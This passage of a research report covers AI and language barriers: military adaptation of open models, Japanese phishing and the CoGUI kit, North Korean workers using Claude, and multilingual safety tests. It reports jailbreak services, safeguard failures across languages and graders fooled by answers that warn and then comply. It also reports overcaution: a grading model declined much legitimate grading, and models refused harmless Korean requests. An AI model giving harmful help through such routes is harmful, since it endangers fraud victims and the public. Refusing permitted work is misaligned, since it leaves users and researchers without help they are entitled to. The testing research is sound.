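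Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents on such distillation, but not all of them show a transfer from American models. In one, military researchers shrank an image-processing model so it could run on a drone. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, part of the research behind the Reuters story, warns that distilled models may lose the safeguards of the originals. Fine-tuned open models carry the same risk, so it isn't a reason to prefer one kind of release over the other.

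### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

Chinese military developers were already using Chinese models before the ChatBIT paper appeared. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found a mix of foreign and Chinese models in patents, purchasing records and company statements. In late 2026, IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* described further purchasing notices from a report by two US House committees. The table gives examples from both, with ChatBIT for comparison.

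| Date | Project or notice | Models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Intelligence chatbot from the contractor DataExa | ChatGLM | Haver |
| June 2024 | ChatBIT | Llama | Zhang and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Patent for a model covering all stages of intelligence work | ChatGLM | Haver |
| October 2024 | Military office network | GLM | IANS |
| December 2024 | Patent for Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan | Haver |
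| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Training ground for cyber operations | DeepSeek | IANS |

ChatGLM and GLM come from Zhipu AI, which developed ChatGLM with Tsinghua University. BLOOM comes from BigScience, an international research project. A document that names a model doesn't prove that anyone used it. DataExa, for example, said its development platform included Llama, BLOOM and ChatGLM, but video of the finished product showed the intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM.

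DeepSeek spread quickly through these documents. Haver found more than 150 references to it in military and defense industry purchasing records by late May 2025, although some were repeated references to the same documents. Reuters found a dozen military tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). BusinessWorld reported that Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders that researchers at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had seen. By 2026, buyers were naming several Chinese models in the same notice. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also found requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek, and points out that many of the models were trained on American-designed chips. The PLA may therefore have replaced American models while still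 depending on American technology.

The notices show what the military wanted, but not how well any of it worked. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of purchasing documents over six months on a site that posts about 25,000 notices a day, and called adoption "nascent". Military researchers complained that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small drones and that V3 sometimes suggested overly aggressive targets. However, public notices leave out secret purchases, so actual use could be wider than they suggest.

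### What the adaptation added

The PLA would probably have lost very little if the ChatBIT team had never adapted Llama. DataExa was already advertising an intelligence chatbot that ran on ChatGLM seven months before the ChatBIT paper appeared. ChatGLM's Chinese developers had released its first open version in March 2023, weeks after Meta announced Llama. That version was smaller than Llama 13B, so Llama may have been the better base for a few months. By the time the ChatBIT paper appeared, Alibaba and others offered larger Chinese models.

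ChatBIT's likely benefits were convenience and vocabulary. An analyst could ask about an American laboratory in Chinese and get an answer in the terms a Chinese officer would expect, without sending the question to a foreign company. That might save time on every report. But the team had collected its training data from the web, so the model probably contained few facts that an analyst with a search engine and translation software couldn't find. A commentary in the military's newspaper, which Haver summarizes, warned that such models are limited to their training data and can't replace up-to-date intelligence.

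A few months later, the same agency found a different use for language skills in a December 2024 patent for turning English websites into Chinese news briefs. Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, is also named on the patent. The tool brings foreign information to Chinese readers, so it depends on good translation. An April 2025 notice from a military or defense industry buyer asked for precise human translation as well as machine translation and a large model. The buyer apparently didn't trust the model alone with everything it needed to read.

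The military also pays intermediaries to install and connect models. Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools that the Jamestown Foundation examined. Many buyers want the model to run on Chinese chips in a closed network and use the military's own documents. DeepSeek already writes Chinese well, so a contractor that can meet these requirements may contribute more than one that improves the model's Chinese.

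The case mostly fits the expectation that capable groups lose only some time without an intermediary. China had engineers who could adapt a foreign model, an army that could pay them, and companies that soon built better models. But Chinese companies also learned from Llama, which weakens the argument. One of them, 01.AI, built its Yi models on Llama's architecture. If Meta's release sped up the development of the Chinese models that replaced Llama, its full contribution to the PLA was larger than ChatBIT's, even if ChatBIT was never used.

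Adaptation could add more when the new training data is secret. The October 2024 patent, from a research institute of the arms maker Norinco, proposes training a model on reports from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images. No outside developer could supply that knowledge, and a model that combined it well might reveal things that analysts miss. But the patent describes only a plan, and Haver warns that those who develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work. If a model made up a troop movement, commanders could also be worse off than with no model.

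To show that ChatBIT had a larger effect, researchers would need to compare four versions of the same model: the original, one trained on more Chinese text, one trained on military material, and one trained on both. Intelligence analysts would write reports with each version, and with a current Chinese model and ordinary search tools, and graders would check the facts rather than the wording. If military training led to half as many errors as even the best Chinese model, the people who adapted the model would deserve much more credit than the published scores justify. Records of daily use would also help, especially if a unit kept choosing ChatBIT after DeepSeek became available.

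Other countries may offer a better test. An army that works in a low-resource language and has no domestic AI companies can't switch to a local equivalent of DeepSeek, so a contractor or volunteer who adapted an open model for it could make a much bigger difference.

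## Fraud and propaganda in languages the authors do not speak

Email fraudsters have to write in a language their victims read, so AI translation might help them more than it helps an army. Japan, the best-documented case, receives a huge amount of phishing (messages that pose as a company or public body to obtain passwords and card numbers), and many of the senders apparently speak Chinese. AI has probably contributed to the rise in phishing there, but ready-made phishing kits and the money in Japanese accounts explain more of it. Security companies and journalists often say that AI broke the language barrier that once protected Japan.

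### Why Japanese seemed to protect its speakers

Ryan Kalember, chief strategy officer of the American email security company Proofpoint, told The Record for its 2025 article *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten* that phishing in Japanese was rare for years because foreign criminals couldn't write the language or match its customs. Japanese wording changes with politeness. A bank asks customers to check something with *go-kakunin kudasai*, while *kakunin shite* is how one would ask a friend. The English words "please check" alone didn't give older translation software enough information to select the right form.

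Kalember argued that language models removed this protection because they supply the cultural context as well as the words. The example was a Japanese supplier asking a stranger at a school district to change its billing details. Someone has to write a message like that for the occasion, and one wrong phrase could expose the fraud.

Most phishing aimed at Japan is simpler. It usually imitates a routine notice from Amazon or a card company, and a criminal who reads no Japanese can copy the wording of a real one. Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* notes that heavy phishing of Japan isn't new and that the company described similar campaigns in 2020. In *Bad sushi*, Arnold (2025) reports from Spamhaus, which publishes lists of known spam senders, that networks at two Chinese telecom companies had been sending phishing emails to Japan for years. So the language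 barrier was already low for mass phishing, though it may have been high for personal messages.

### Proofpoint's figures

Much of the alarm about Japan rests on three Proofpoint figures. The best known is that over 80% of the world's scam emails targeted Japan in May 2025. According to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May*, Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails that month but could analyze only the 240 million that contained sender data. Of those, 81.4%, or about 195 million, targeted Japanese speakers. Japan's true share could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the other 530 million did, to 94%, if all of them did.

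Proofpoint also counted 172 million messages in January 2025 from campaigns using a phishing kit that it calls CoGUI. A phishing kit is a package of software and fake web pages that criminals can buy. Most of the CoGUI campaigns posed as Amazon.

Phishing emails aimed at Japan fell from an average of 1.3 million a day to about 350,000 during the Lunar New Year holidays of February 15 to 23, 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Phishing Attacks Against Japan Drop Over 70% During Lunar New Year Holidays*, a summary of Proofpoint's analysis. Proofpoint saw a similar dip the year before and found more phishing on weekdays than at weekends.

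Proofpoint sells email protection, so it gains when Japanese companies worry about phishing. It also counts only the email it can see, which it estimates is about a quarter of the world's total, and it would see more Japanese phishing if it had many Japanese customers. But other evidence confirms that phishing rose. The public reported 2,454,297 phishing messages in 2025 to the Council of Anti-Phishing Japan, an industry body. That was a record and about 1.4 times the 2024 total, according to Adnkronos' *226 Ransomware Attacks Reported in Japan in 2025* (2026), a story from the Japanese news agency Jiji.

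The holiday dip is good evidence that many of the senders follow a Chinese calendar. It also suggests that people still do much of the work, since a fully automated operation could continue through the holiday. Some senders did continue. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, describes emails from February 19 and 20 that posed as Japanese brands, apparently all from one group using Chinese mail software. The dip doesn't show whether a person or an AI model wrote the emails.

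Yukimi Sota of Proofpoint's Japanese branch suggested that a foreign government might be behind the campaigns. But a schedule that follows office hours and holidays fits an ordinary criminal business just as well. Researchers who watched the sellers of such kits also found that many fear the Chinese authorities, which would be odd if the sellers worked for them.

### Whether AI caused the rise

Sota told Kyodo News that generative AI had let fraudsters write natural sentences and break through the language barrier. The timing of the rise in Proofpoint's count of scam emails doesn't fit this explanation well. The count began to climb sharply around February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That increase seems to be worldwide, so it may be weak evidence about Japan. A much larger jump came in 2025, from between 100 and 200 million a month to more than 500 million, but by then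 ChatGPT had been available for two years. Criminals may have taken that long to adopt it.

The emails also often read unnaturally, which suggests that AI had not transformed them. Arnold wrote in October 2025 that they "never quite read the way a native speaker would phrase them" and that the senders made up for it with volume, persistence and money. Ten months later, the anti-phishing council reported similar problems in its monthly report, *2026/08 フィッシング報告状況* (2026). Many emails used phrases that no company would use with a customer, or didn't name the company they claimed to be from. Some still contained what looked like the sender's instructions to an AI model.

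Those leftover instructions are the most direct evidence that phishers use AI to write to Japanese victims. They also suggest that nobody who reads Japanese checked the result. A sender who mails a million people can succeed despite such mistakes, because a few careless readers are enough. But the council learns of most emails because someone recognized them as fake, so it probably sees too few of the convincing ones.

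The use of AI also can't explain why the senders chose Japan. Current models write good Korean, German and French, and all three models did worst in Japanese on Moskvina's puzzles. If AI had removed language barriers everywhere, phishing should have spread across many countries instead of concentrating on one.

The 2026 numbers support the same conclusion. Reports averaged about 205,000 a month in 2025, but fell to about 122,000 a month in the first half of 2026, when there were about 730,000 in total, according to Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026). The council received 82,338 reports in August and, according to TECH+'s *氏名入りフィッシングメールを確認、9月の報告件数は約15%増* (2026), 94,661 in September, so reports were rising again but were still less than half the 2025 average. AI models became better and cheaper throughout this period, so if they were the main cause,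 phishing should have kept growing.

Proofpoint's figures suggest that the messages really did become less common, although people may just have grown tired of reporting them. Users of one kit, CoGUI, sent 172 million messages in January 2025, or about 5.5 million a day. Before the 2026 holiday, all senders together sent 1.3 million a day. Proofpoint may not have counted the same way both times.

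### A phishing kit sold in Chinese

The spread of CoGUI fits the 2025 surge better. *Beyond CoGUI*, a conference presentation by Liu, Song and colleagues, traced the kit to a developer who began advertising it in Chinese in September 2024. By the end of that year, the developer was offering fake pages for more than 40 Japanese services. In January 2025, when Proofpoint counted 172 million messages, about 500 copies of the kit's control panel were online at once.

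CoGUI repackages and localizes existing techniques, much like the image-software installers that Chinese hobbyists built. A buyer who reads only Chinese follows Chinese instructions and gets a convincing Japanese page. The developer also followed Japanese news and changes in Japanese companies' security, and updated the pages to match. Liu's team concludes that the kit lets people with little skill run sophisticated campaigns on a large scale. Neither the team nor Proofpoint's technical report attributes this to AI.

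The developer also gave buyers a reason to target Japan. One advertisement presented phishing as revenge for Japan's invasion of China in the 1930s and 1940s. It is hard to know whether buyers cared about this or only wanted money.

The kit's temporary shutdown in May 2025 gives a rough idea of how much buyers depended on it. Proofpoint published its report on May 6, and about two weeks later the developer panicked and closed the service. Liu's team found more than 1,100 web domains linked to the kit in April and well under 100 in June. The same developer then opened a successor under a new name, and by November the number had risen to about 560.

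This looks like a large contribution from one intermediary, but the evidence is mixed. In May, the developer made the kit harder to recognize, so the researchers may have failed to detect some of the missing domains. Proofpoint also recorded its highest count that month. Some customers could keep using copies they had already downloaded, and others made a pirated version. In the terms used for the bookkeeper in Laos, someone else can sometimes remove an obstacle again within weeks.

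Legal pressure had a similar effect on a rival kit. Google sued the people behind it in November 2025, and they shut it down the next day. They relaunched it in December, but it was much less popular. Liu's team thinks legal action works because the developers avoid risk and the market needs time to recover after each relaunch.

Criminals may also have used the kit and AI together. A kit supplies the fake web page, but a criminal still needs an email that persuades people to visit it, which AI can write in seconds. AI may also have made the kit developer's work easier. Even then, many buyers would have depended on one person for their Japanese pages, so removing the developer would still have mattered.

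### What Japanese accounts are worth

Criminals might choose Japan simply because it pays. The National Police Agency's annual report, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), has the best figures on the money involved.

| Type of fraud | Amount in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized bank transfers | ¥10.4 billion | up about 20% |
| Misuse of credit cards | ¥51 billion | down about 9% |
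| "Special fraud," mostly by phone or other remote contact | ¥141.4 billion | up 97% |
| Investment and romance scams on social media | ¥182.7 billion | up 44% |
| Unauthorized trades in brokerage accounts | ¥740.8 billion in trades | not given |

News reports disagree about these amounts, partly because the last row measures trades rather than losses. Adnkronos calls the ¥740.8 billion "damage," but it is the total value of the shares that criminals bought and sold in other people's accounts. If a thief takes over an account, sells ¥1 million of shares and uses the money to buy a little-known stock, that counts as ¥2 million of trades. If the stock then falls by 40%, the owner has lost ¥400,000. Particle.news' *Japan's 2025 Cybercrime* misstates the bank losses as ¥103.97 billion, ten times the police figure of ¥10.397 billion.

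The brokerage thefts show how strongly profit and risk influence criminals. The thefts surged between March and May 2025. In the case that led to arrests that November, police say a group bought shares, used stolen accounts to push up the price, and then sold at a profit. The public reported 316,414 phishing emails posing as brokers in 2025, about 13% of all reports. Liu's team found that the kit's developer had removed all the fake broker pages in November 2025, apparently to attract less attention. By August 2026, this kind of theft had fallen to a low level and only three brokers' names appeared in reported emails, although criminals still had AI.

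The increase in phishing also didn't bring in more money from individuals' bank accounts. Companies lost about ¥4.7 billion in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2024, according to China Daily (2026). That leaves about ¥5.7 billion for individuals, compared with at least ¥7.5 billion the year before. Individuals' losses therefore fell by roughly a quarter or more while phishing reports rose by 40%, though some of the criminals who had been emptying their bank accounts may have moved on to their brokerage accounts. Companies' losses seem to have risen largely because of phone calls in which callers posed as bank staff, asked for an email address and sent a link. One company lost more than ¥400 million.

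Poor email filtering may be another reason phishers choose Japan. Spamhaus had long included the Chinese networks in one of its lists, which didn't seem to bother the phishers. When it added the networks to a second list in 2023, the phishers quickly moved to other addresses. Arnold infers that many Japanese email providers used only the second list. Spamhaus has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes both lists, but the phishers' reaction supports it. Trend Micro's *個人セキュリティ脅威予測2026* (2026), a forecast from a company that sells security software, likewise predicts that fraud groups will see Japan as a cost-effective target.

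Valuable accounts and weak filters probably explain why phishers chose Japan, and the kit helps explain why the surge came in late 2024 and 2025. AI made the emails cheaper to write and probably somewhat better. To test AI's contribution more fairly, researchers could have Japanese readers rate phishing emails from 2021 and 2025 without knowing the dates, and compare how many people clicked on each. If the newer emails read much better and fooled many more people, AI would explain more of the surge.

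### Scams that need a conversation

AI should matter more in scams where the criminal has to reply to each victim, such as romance fraud, than in phishing, where a fake Amazon page can be the same for everyone. The table shows how much more money criminals take through scams that require replies. In the first half of 2026, losses from online fraud rose another 45% to ¥175.5 billion, even as phishing reports fell.

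In the clearest Japanese case of AI supplying the language, a group in India showed people false virus warnings and charged them for fake technical support. Japanese police found that the group had used generative AI to choose targets, create the warnings and translate them into Japanese. Indian police arrested six suspects in May 2025, and the following month a Japanese government agency received only 85 inquiries about such warnings, far fewer than before. A handful of people using AI may have caused a large part of the problem. But translated text alone doesn't explain who spoke to the victims when they phoned the support line.

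Other gangs recruit people who already speak the language. Japanese police describe groups that hire members through social media with promises of quick, easy money. Some people accepted an online acquaintance's invitation to travel abroad and were made to take part in fraud. A Japanese speaker on the phone can do everything a translation model can and sounds more natural, so a gang with enough recruits gains little from AI translation. The rise in losses alone is therefore not good evidence of AI's effect.

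Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and demand payment, which can take long negotiations. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, from October 2026, cites a researcher at a British defense institute who thinks AI has made Japan more attractive to these gangs because they can now negotiate in Japanese. Japan had 123 known ransomware cases in the first half of 2026, a record for a half-year but only seven more than a year earlier. If a major barrier had just fallen, the increase would probably have been larger. Large companies can find someone who reads English, so the language barrier may never have protected them much.

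Some criminals in Japan, by contrast, knew the language but needed technical help. Police in Osaka arrested a 36-year-old man who had used generative AI to modify a fake shopping site. In Tokyo, they arrested a 17-year-old student who had used it to write a program that sent about 7.24 million unauthorized commands to an internet café chain's server and exposed its members' data. AI supplied the programming in both cases, and neither person needed a translator or a reseller of kits.

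### North Korean remote workers

North Koreans who take remote jobs abroad under false names have to keep up the deception for months. Their wages help fund the North Korean government. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that such workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once American technology companies had hired them. Some apparently couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. North Korea had previously spent years training people for these jobs, so the number of trained workers limited the size of the scheme.

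A ready-made Japanese page is enough for phishing, but nobody can write all of a programmer's messages in advance. A manager may ask why a test failed, or a colleague may joke about the weather. A multilingual model can help with each message as it comes up, and with the code. This case therefore fits the expectation that models make language intermediaries unnecessary much better than Japanese phishing does. Anthropic could see how heavily the workers relied on Claude but could only infer how they would have managed without it. Another chatbot would presumably have served many of them nearly as well.

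Later evidence suggests that the scheme kept growing. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that the number was rising by 27% a quarter. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

The workers still needed people to do what AI couldn't. Employers send laptops to a home address and expect staff to connect from the right country. Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, hosted such laptops for North Korean workers and helped them get jobs at 309 American companies, according to the US Justice Department. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Better English is of little use to a worker without an American address, so laptop hosts may now matter more than translators.

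### Extremist groups and translation

Extremist media groups also use AI to reach people in other languages. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps online platforms deal with terrorist material, reported in 2023 that a supporter of Islamic State had described using AI to transcribe and translate the group's Arabic propaganda.

A decade ago, Islamic State's media wing was already publishing in English, French, German and Russian without relying on AI, because it had foreign members who spoke those languages. For such a group, AI mostly saves time and replaces translators the group has lost. It could do more for a small group with no foreign members, or for languages that nobody in the group speaks.

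Translation mistakes also affect propaganda differently from fraud. A clumsy phrase can alert a bank customer to a scam, but a sympathizer who went looking for a sermon will probably forgive it. A bad translation of a religious argument, however, may embarrass the group among the people it hopes to recruit. The number of translated posts shows how much these groups can produce, but not how many people they persuade. To find out whether translation attracts followers, researchers would have to check whether a group gained followers who speak a language soon after it began publishing in that language.

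### Criminal markets for AI services

Criminals can buy help misusing chatbots instead of working out how to do it themselves. Sellers offer prompts that get around a model's safeguards, access to a model with those prompts built in, or finished products such as phishing pages. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Cui and colleagues examined 212 malicious services built on language models. They identified eight underlying models and 182 prompts for getting around safeguards.

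So, many of these sellers had repackaged an existing AI model instead of building a criminal one. Relay operators in China do the same for customers who mostly want the model for ordinary work. The seller may add quite a lot for a buyer whose requests the model refuses, but nothing for one who only wants a polite Japanese sentence about a late parcel, which any chatbot will write. When a developer blocks the seller's prompts, the product may stop working for every buyer at once.

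The market has grown, but that doesn't show that the products work. Buyers who have been cheated can hardly complain to the police, and even the relays in China often supplied a worse model than they advertised. The evidence that CoGUI works is firmer than for most such products, because investigators could see hundreds of copies in use and the web pages they produced.

### How defenders use translation

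Investigators face a language barrier too. Much of the planning and selling happens in Russian or Chinese, and few police forces have enough people who read both the language and its criminal slang. In English, for example, "dumps" can mean data copied from bank cards, and software that translated the word literally would produce nonsense.

In 2025, Mischinger and colleagues studied machine translation of crime forums in languages other than English. In 2024, Valeros and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to translate the chats of a Russian-speaking hacker group, and estimated that it cost between 1/430 and 1/23,000 as much as a human translator. At those prices, a small police unit could translate a whole forum and have a linguist check only the few conversations that matter. It would still need the linguist because an investigator who misreads a message may accuse the wrong person,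 while a phisher's mistake loses only one victim.

Defenders can also use AI to detect phishing in languages where they have few examples. A detector trained on English emails may apply some of what it learned to Japanese, since a threat to close an account by midnight looks suspicious in either language. But genuine Japanese notices may use stock phrases unlike anything in the English examples, and a detector that blocked them would annoy customers. Tests for use in Japan therefore need to measure how many real notices the detector blocks as well as how many scams it catches. Japan's police agency began using generative AI in February 2026 to help decide whether suspicious websites are phishing sites.

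Email providers can check, without reading a message, whether it really came from the domain, or web address, it claims to come from. This stops a criminal from using a bank's real domain, but not from registering a new one. Of the phishing emails that reached one of the Japanese council's test addresses in August 2026, 67.7% came from the senders' own domains, and 94.2% of those passed the check. So nearly two-thirds of all the phishing emails looked technically valid.

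The council recommends that companies make their genuine emails easier to recognize, for example with a verified logo beside the message. Customers then don't have to judge whether the Japanese sounds natural, which will get harder as AI improves. The logo protects only customers whose email service displays it and who notice when it is missing.

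## Whether safeguards hold in other languages

Some criminals pay for ways around a model's safeguards, the training and filters that developers use to make it refuse harmful requests. If safeguards work less well in Swahili than in English, someone writing in Swahili can get help that the same model would refuse to give in English. In recent tests, some models refused less often in other languages than in English, but others refused more often. In the most detailed test, answers in Korean contained less harmful material than answers in English.

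### Why refusal may not carry over from English

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with suitable answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they rarely do this in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of widely written ones. A model trained to refuse an English request will probably refuse the Thai version too if it processes both similarly. If it processes them differently, the English training may have little effect in Thai.

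Many hosted services also use filters, separate programs that check requests and answers. A filter trained on English may miss a dangerous request in Telugu. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the models, the filters or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Users who run an open-weight model can leave the filter out, and then the model's own training is the only safeguard.

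Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that models refused harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training text, as Zhang, Patel and colleagues note in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026).

### Ten languages tested by safety institutes

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards or instructions). People fluent in each language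 then judged whether the answers were safe and relevant.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes don't reveal which model is which. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but none by more than about 15 percentage points. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model answered only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

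Some answers passed for the wrong reason. One French answer was acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the request. When prompted in Cantonese, one model replied entirely in English half the time, and both models often replied in Mandarin. Some Telugu answers made no sense. A model that can't follow a question can't do much harm by answering it, but it also can't help with ordinary tasks such as a Telugu speaker's schoolwork.

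The models are also at least 22 months old, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) named both in February 2025. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models. The institutes' findings about grading are more useful, because researchers still grade most safety tests with AI.

### How far to trust automated graders

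People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another AI model grade them. The institutes' human annotators disagreed with such a grader on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% or less.

The automated grader and human experts disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The grader often accepted these answers, which made the models look safer than they were. If 70% of a model's Japanese answers were acceptable and every disagreement were of this kind, the automated score would be about 89%. That 19-point error would be larger than the gap Vij and colleagues found between English and any other language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said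 the automated results had looked fairly similar across languages until human experts checked them.

The grader also missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the answer. Farsi answers often began with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem rude. A grader that only looks for refusals where English answers usually put them will therefore count too few.

The amount of training text doesn't explain which languages were hardest to grade, since Japanese has plenty and Swahili has little. Some of the variation may come from differences between annotators, because each institute annotated its own languages, often with only one or two reviewers. The Japanese annotators may have been stricter than the Kenyan ones.

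### Korean and American versions of the same request

A translated prompt may still mention American agencies and cities, so a model's response could depend on the place as well as the language. Transcreation means translating a test item and replacing its places, institutions and people with local equivalents. For example, a question about hiding income from the American tax office would become one about the Korean tax office.

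*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) used transcreation to separate the two effects. The researchers came from Korea's AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Their test has 3,810 prompts, made from 1,235 tasks on four subjects: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, crime, and leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information. Of these tasks, 565 don't depend on any country and appear in both English and Korean. The other 670 name particular places or institutions, and each has four versions: English or Korean, with an American or a Korean setting.

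Specialists wrote the prompts to get around safeguards, and native Korean speakers translated and adapted them without using AI. The team gave the prompts to ten general models and four from Korean companies.

Each task comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains a particular kind of harmful information. Each question has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how dangerous the information would be. An answer's score is the total weight of the questions marked yes, divided by the total weight of all the task's questions. For example, if a task has four questions weighted 1, 1, 2 and 3, an answer with harmful information on one question of weight 1 and the question of weight 2 scores 3/7, or about 0.43. A refusal scores 0. The model's tier-weighted risk score is its average score over all tasks, multiplied by 100.

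To measure the effect of language, the team subtracted each model's Korean score from its English score on the 565 tasks that aren't specific to any country.

The score was lower in Korean for 12 of the 14 models, by about 10 points on average. The drop appeared in all four subjects, from 7.9 points for weapons of mass destruction and explosives to 12.9 for leaks. Moving a task from an American to a Korean setting lowered the score by roughly another 4 points, although Lee and colleagues had expected Korean settings to get past safeguards designed around Western examples.

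More refusals would lower the score, so the team also compared only the prompts that a model had answered. The table shows those results, with a positive number meaning the answers were less harmful in Korean.

| Model | Type | English score minus Korean score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General, closed | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General, closed | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General, closed | 4.3 |
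| o4-mini | General, closed | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General, closed | −0.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | General, open | 28.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General, open | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | General, open | 16.3 |
| Kimi K2 | General, open | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 | General, open | −3.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X | Korean | 19.0 |
| K-EXAONE | Korean | 14.8 |
| Kanana 2 | Korean | 8.0 |
| Solar Open | Korean | 4.4 |

The average is about 9 points for the general models and nearly 12 for the Korean ones. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 are too small to distinguish from zero.

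Grading errors probably don't explain the result, although they make its size less certain. Lee's team used a majority vote of three AI graders, all of which were also among the models tested. The team couldn't use the most accurate single grader, Claude Opus 4.5, on its own because it declined to grade more than a fifth of the answers. The panel's scores correlated less closely with human scores on prompts translated into Korean (0.75) than on the English originals (0.86). But people who graded a sample of 97 tasks also found less harm in Korean for all five models they checked, and the difference was clear for two of them.

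The extra caution in Korean also extended to harmless requests. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, and closed models refused 7.0% of these counterparts in English and 11.3% in Korean. Their refusals of harmful prompts rose by almost the same amount, from 61.2% to 65.9%. These models therefore seem to be more cautious in general in Korean, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When the setting was also Korean, they refused 14.7% of the harmless requests, about twice the English rate. A safety officer in Busan who asks which cleaning products not to mix is therefore more likely to be refused than one in Boston.

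### What happened with plain requests

Specialists had refined the original prompts by trying them repeatedly on American models. Lee's team wondered whether translation had spoiled wording that worked only in English, so it reduced every task to a plain request of one or two sentences. The models answered only 9.6% of these, and the average difference between the languages fell to just 0.9 points.

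That average is small, but the models differed widely. The five closed models answered less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points. All five open general models answered more often in Korean, by an average of 6.0 points. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X answered less often in Korean by 15.0 points and Kanana 2 by 7.1 points, while the other two answered about as often in both languages.

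The older finding that safeguards weaken outside English still holds for open general models when the request is simple. An unskilled person is more likely to type a plain question than a carefully built prompt, so a test that uses simple requests may be closer to ordinary misuse.

Lee and colleagues conclude that open models did better in Korean on the original prompts mainly because the tricks in the wording lost their force in translation. That is plausible, but the two tests measure different things. The plain-request test counts whether a model answered at all, while the risk score measures how much harmful information the answer contained, so an open model could answer more often in Korean and still reveal less harmful information each time. Refusal rates alone do support the team's view, though. Open models refused the original prompts slightly more often in Korean than in English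 (26.5% against 23.2%), but they refused the plain requests less often in Korean.

Two other Korean tests that Lee's team discusses found that adapting requests to Korea made them more likely to succeed. One used AI-written prompts, and the other added images and new questions about sensitive Korean topics. The 10-point difference therefore comes from one set of prompts and shouldn't be read as a general property of Korean.

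The team also repeated an older ten-language test on 13 newer models, which gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. The gap was close to zero for most of the leading models. The two models that AI Singapore adapted for SEA-LION v3 differed widely, with a gap of 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Gemma 2 9B. The choice of base model may therefore determine how well safeguards work in Southeast Asian languages before adaptation weakens or restores them.

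### Why safeguards differ between models

A model may answer a harmful request in Swahili because its safeguards are weak in general, because they are weak in Swahili, or because the translator got the request wrong. Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford University, tried to measure these causes separately. They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 16 models, most of them at several settings that control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 model configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, which produced about 1.9 million answers to grade.

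The method comes from school exams, where a pupil may fail a question because the pupil is weak or because the question is hard. The chance of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is how safe the model is overall, and δ adjusts that for the language. β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely, γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the total into a probability. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

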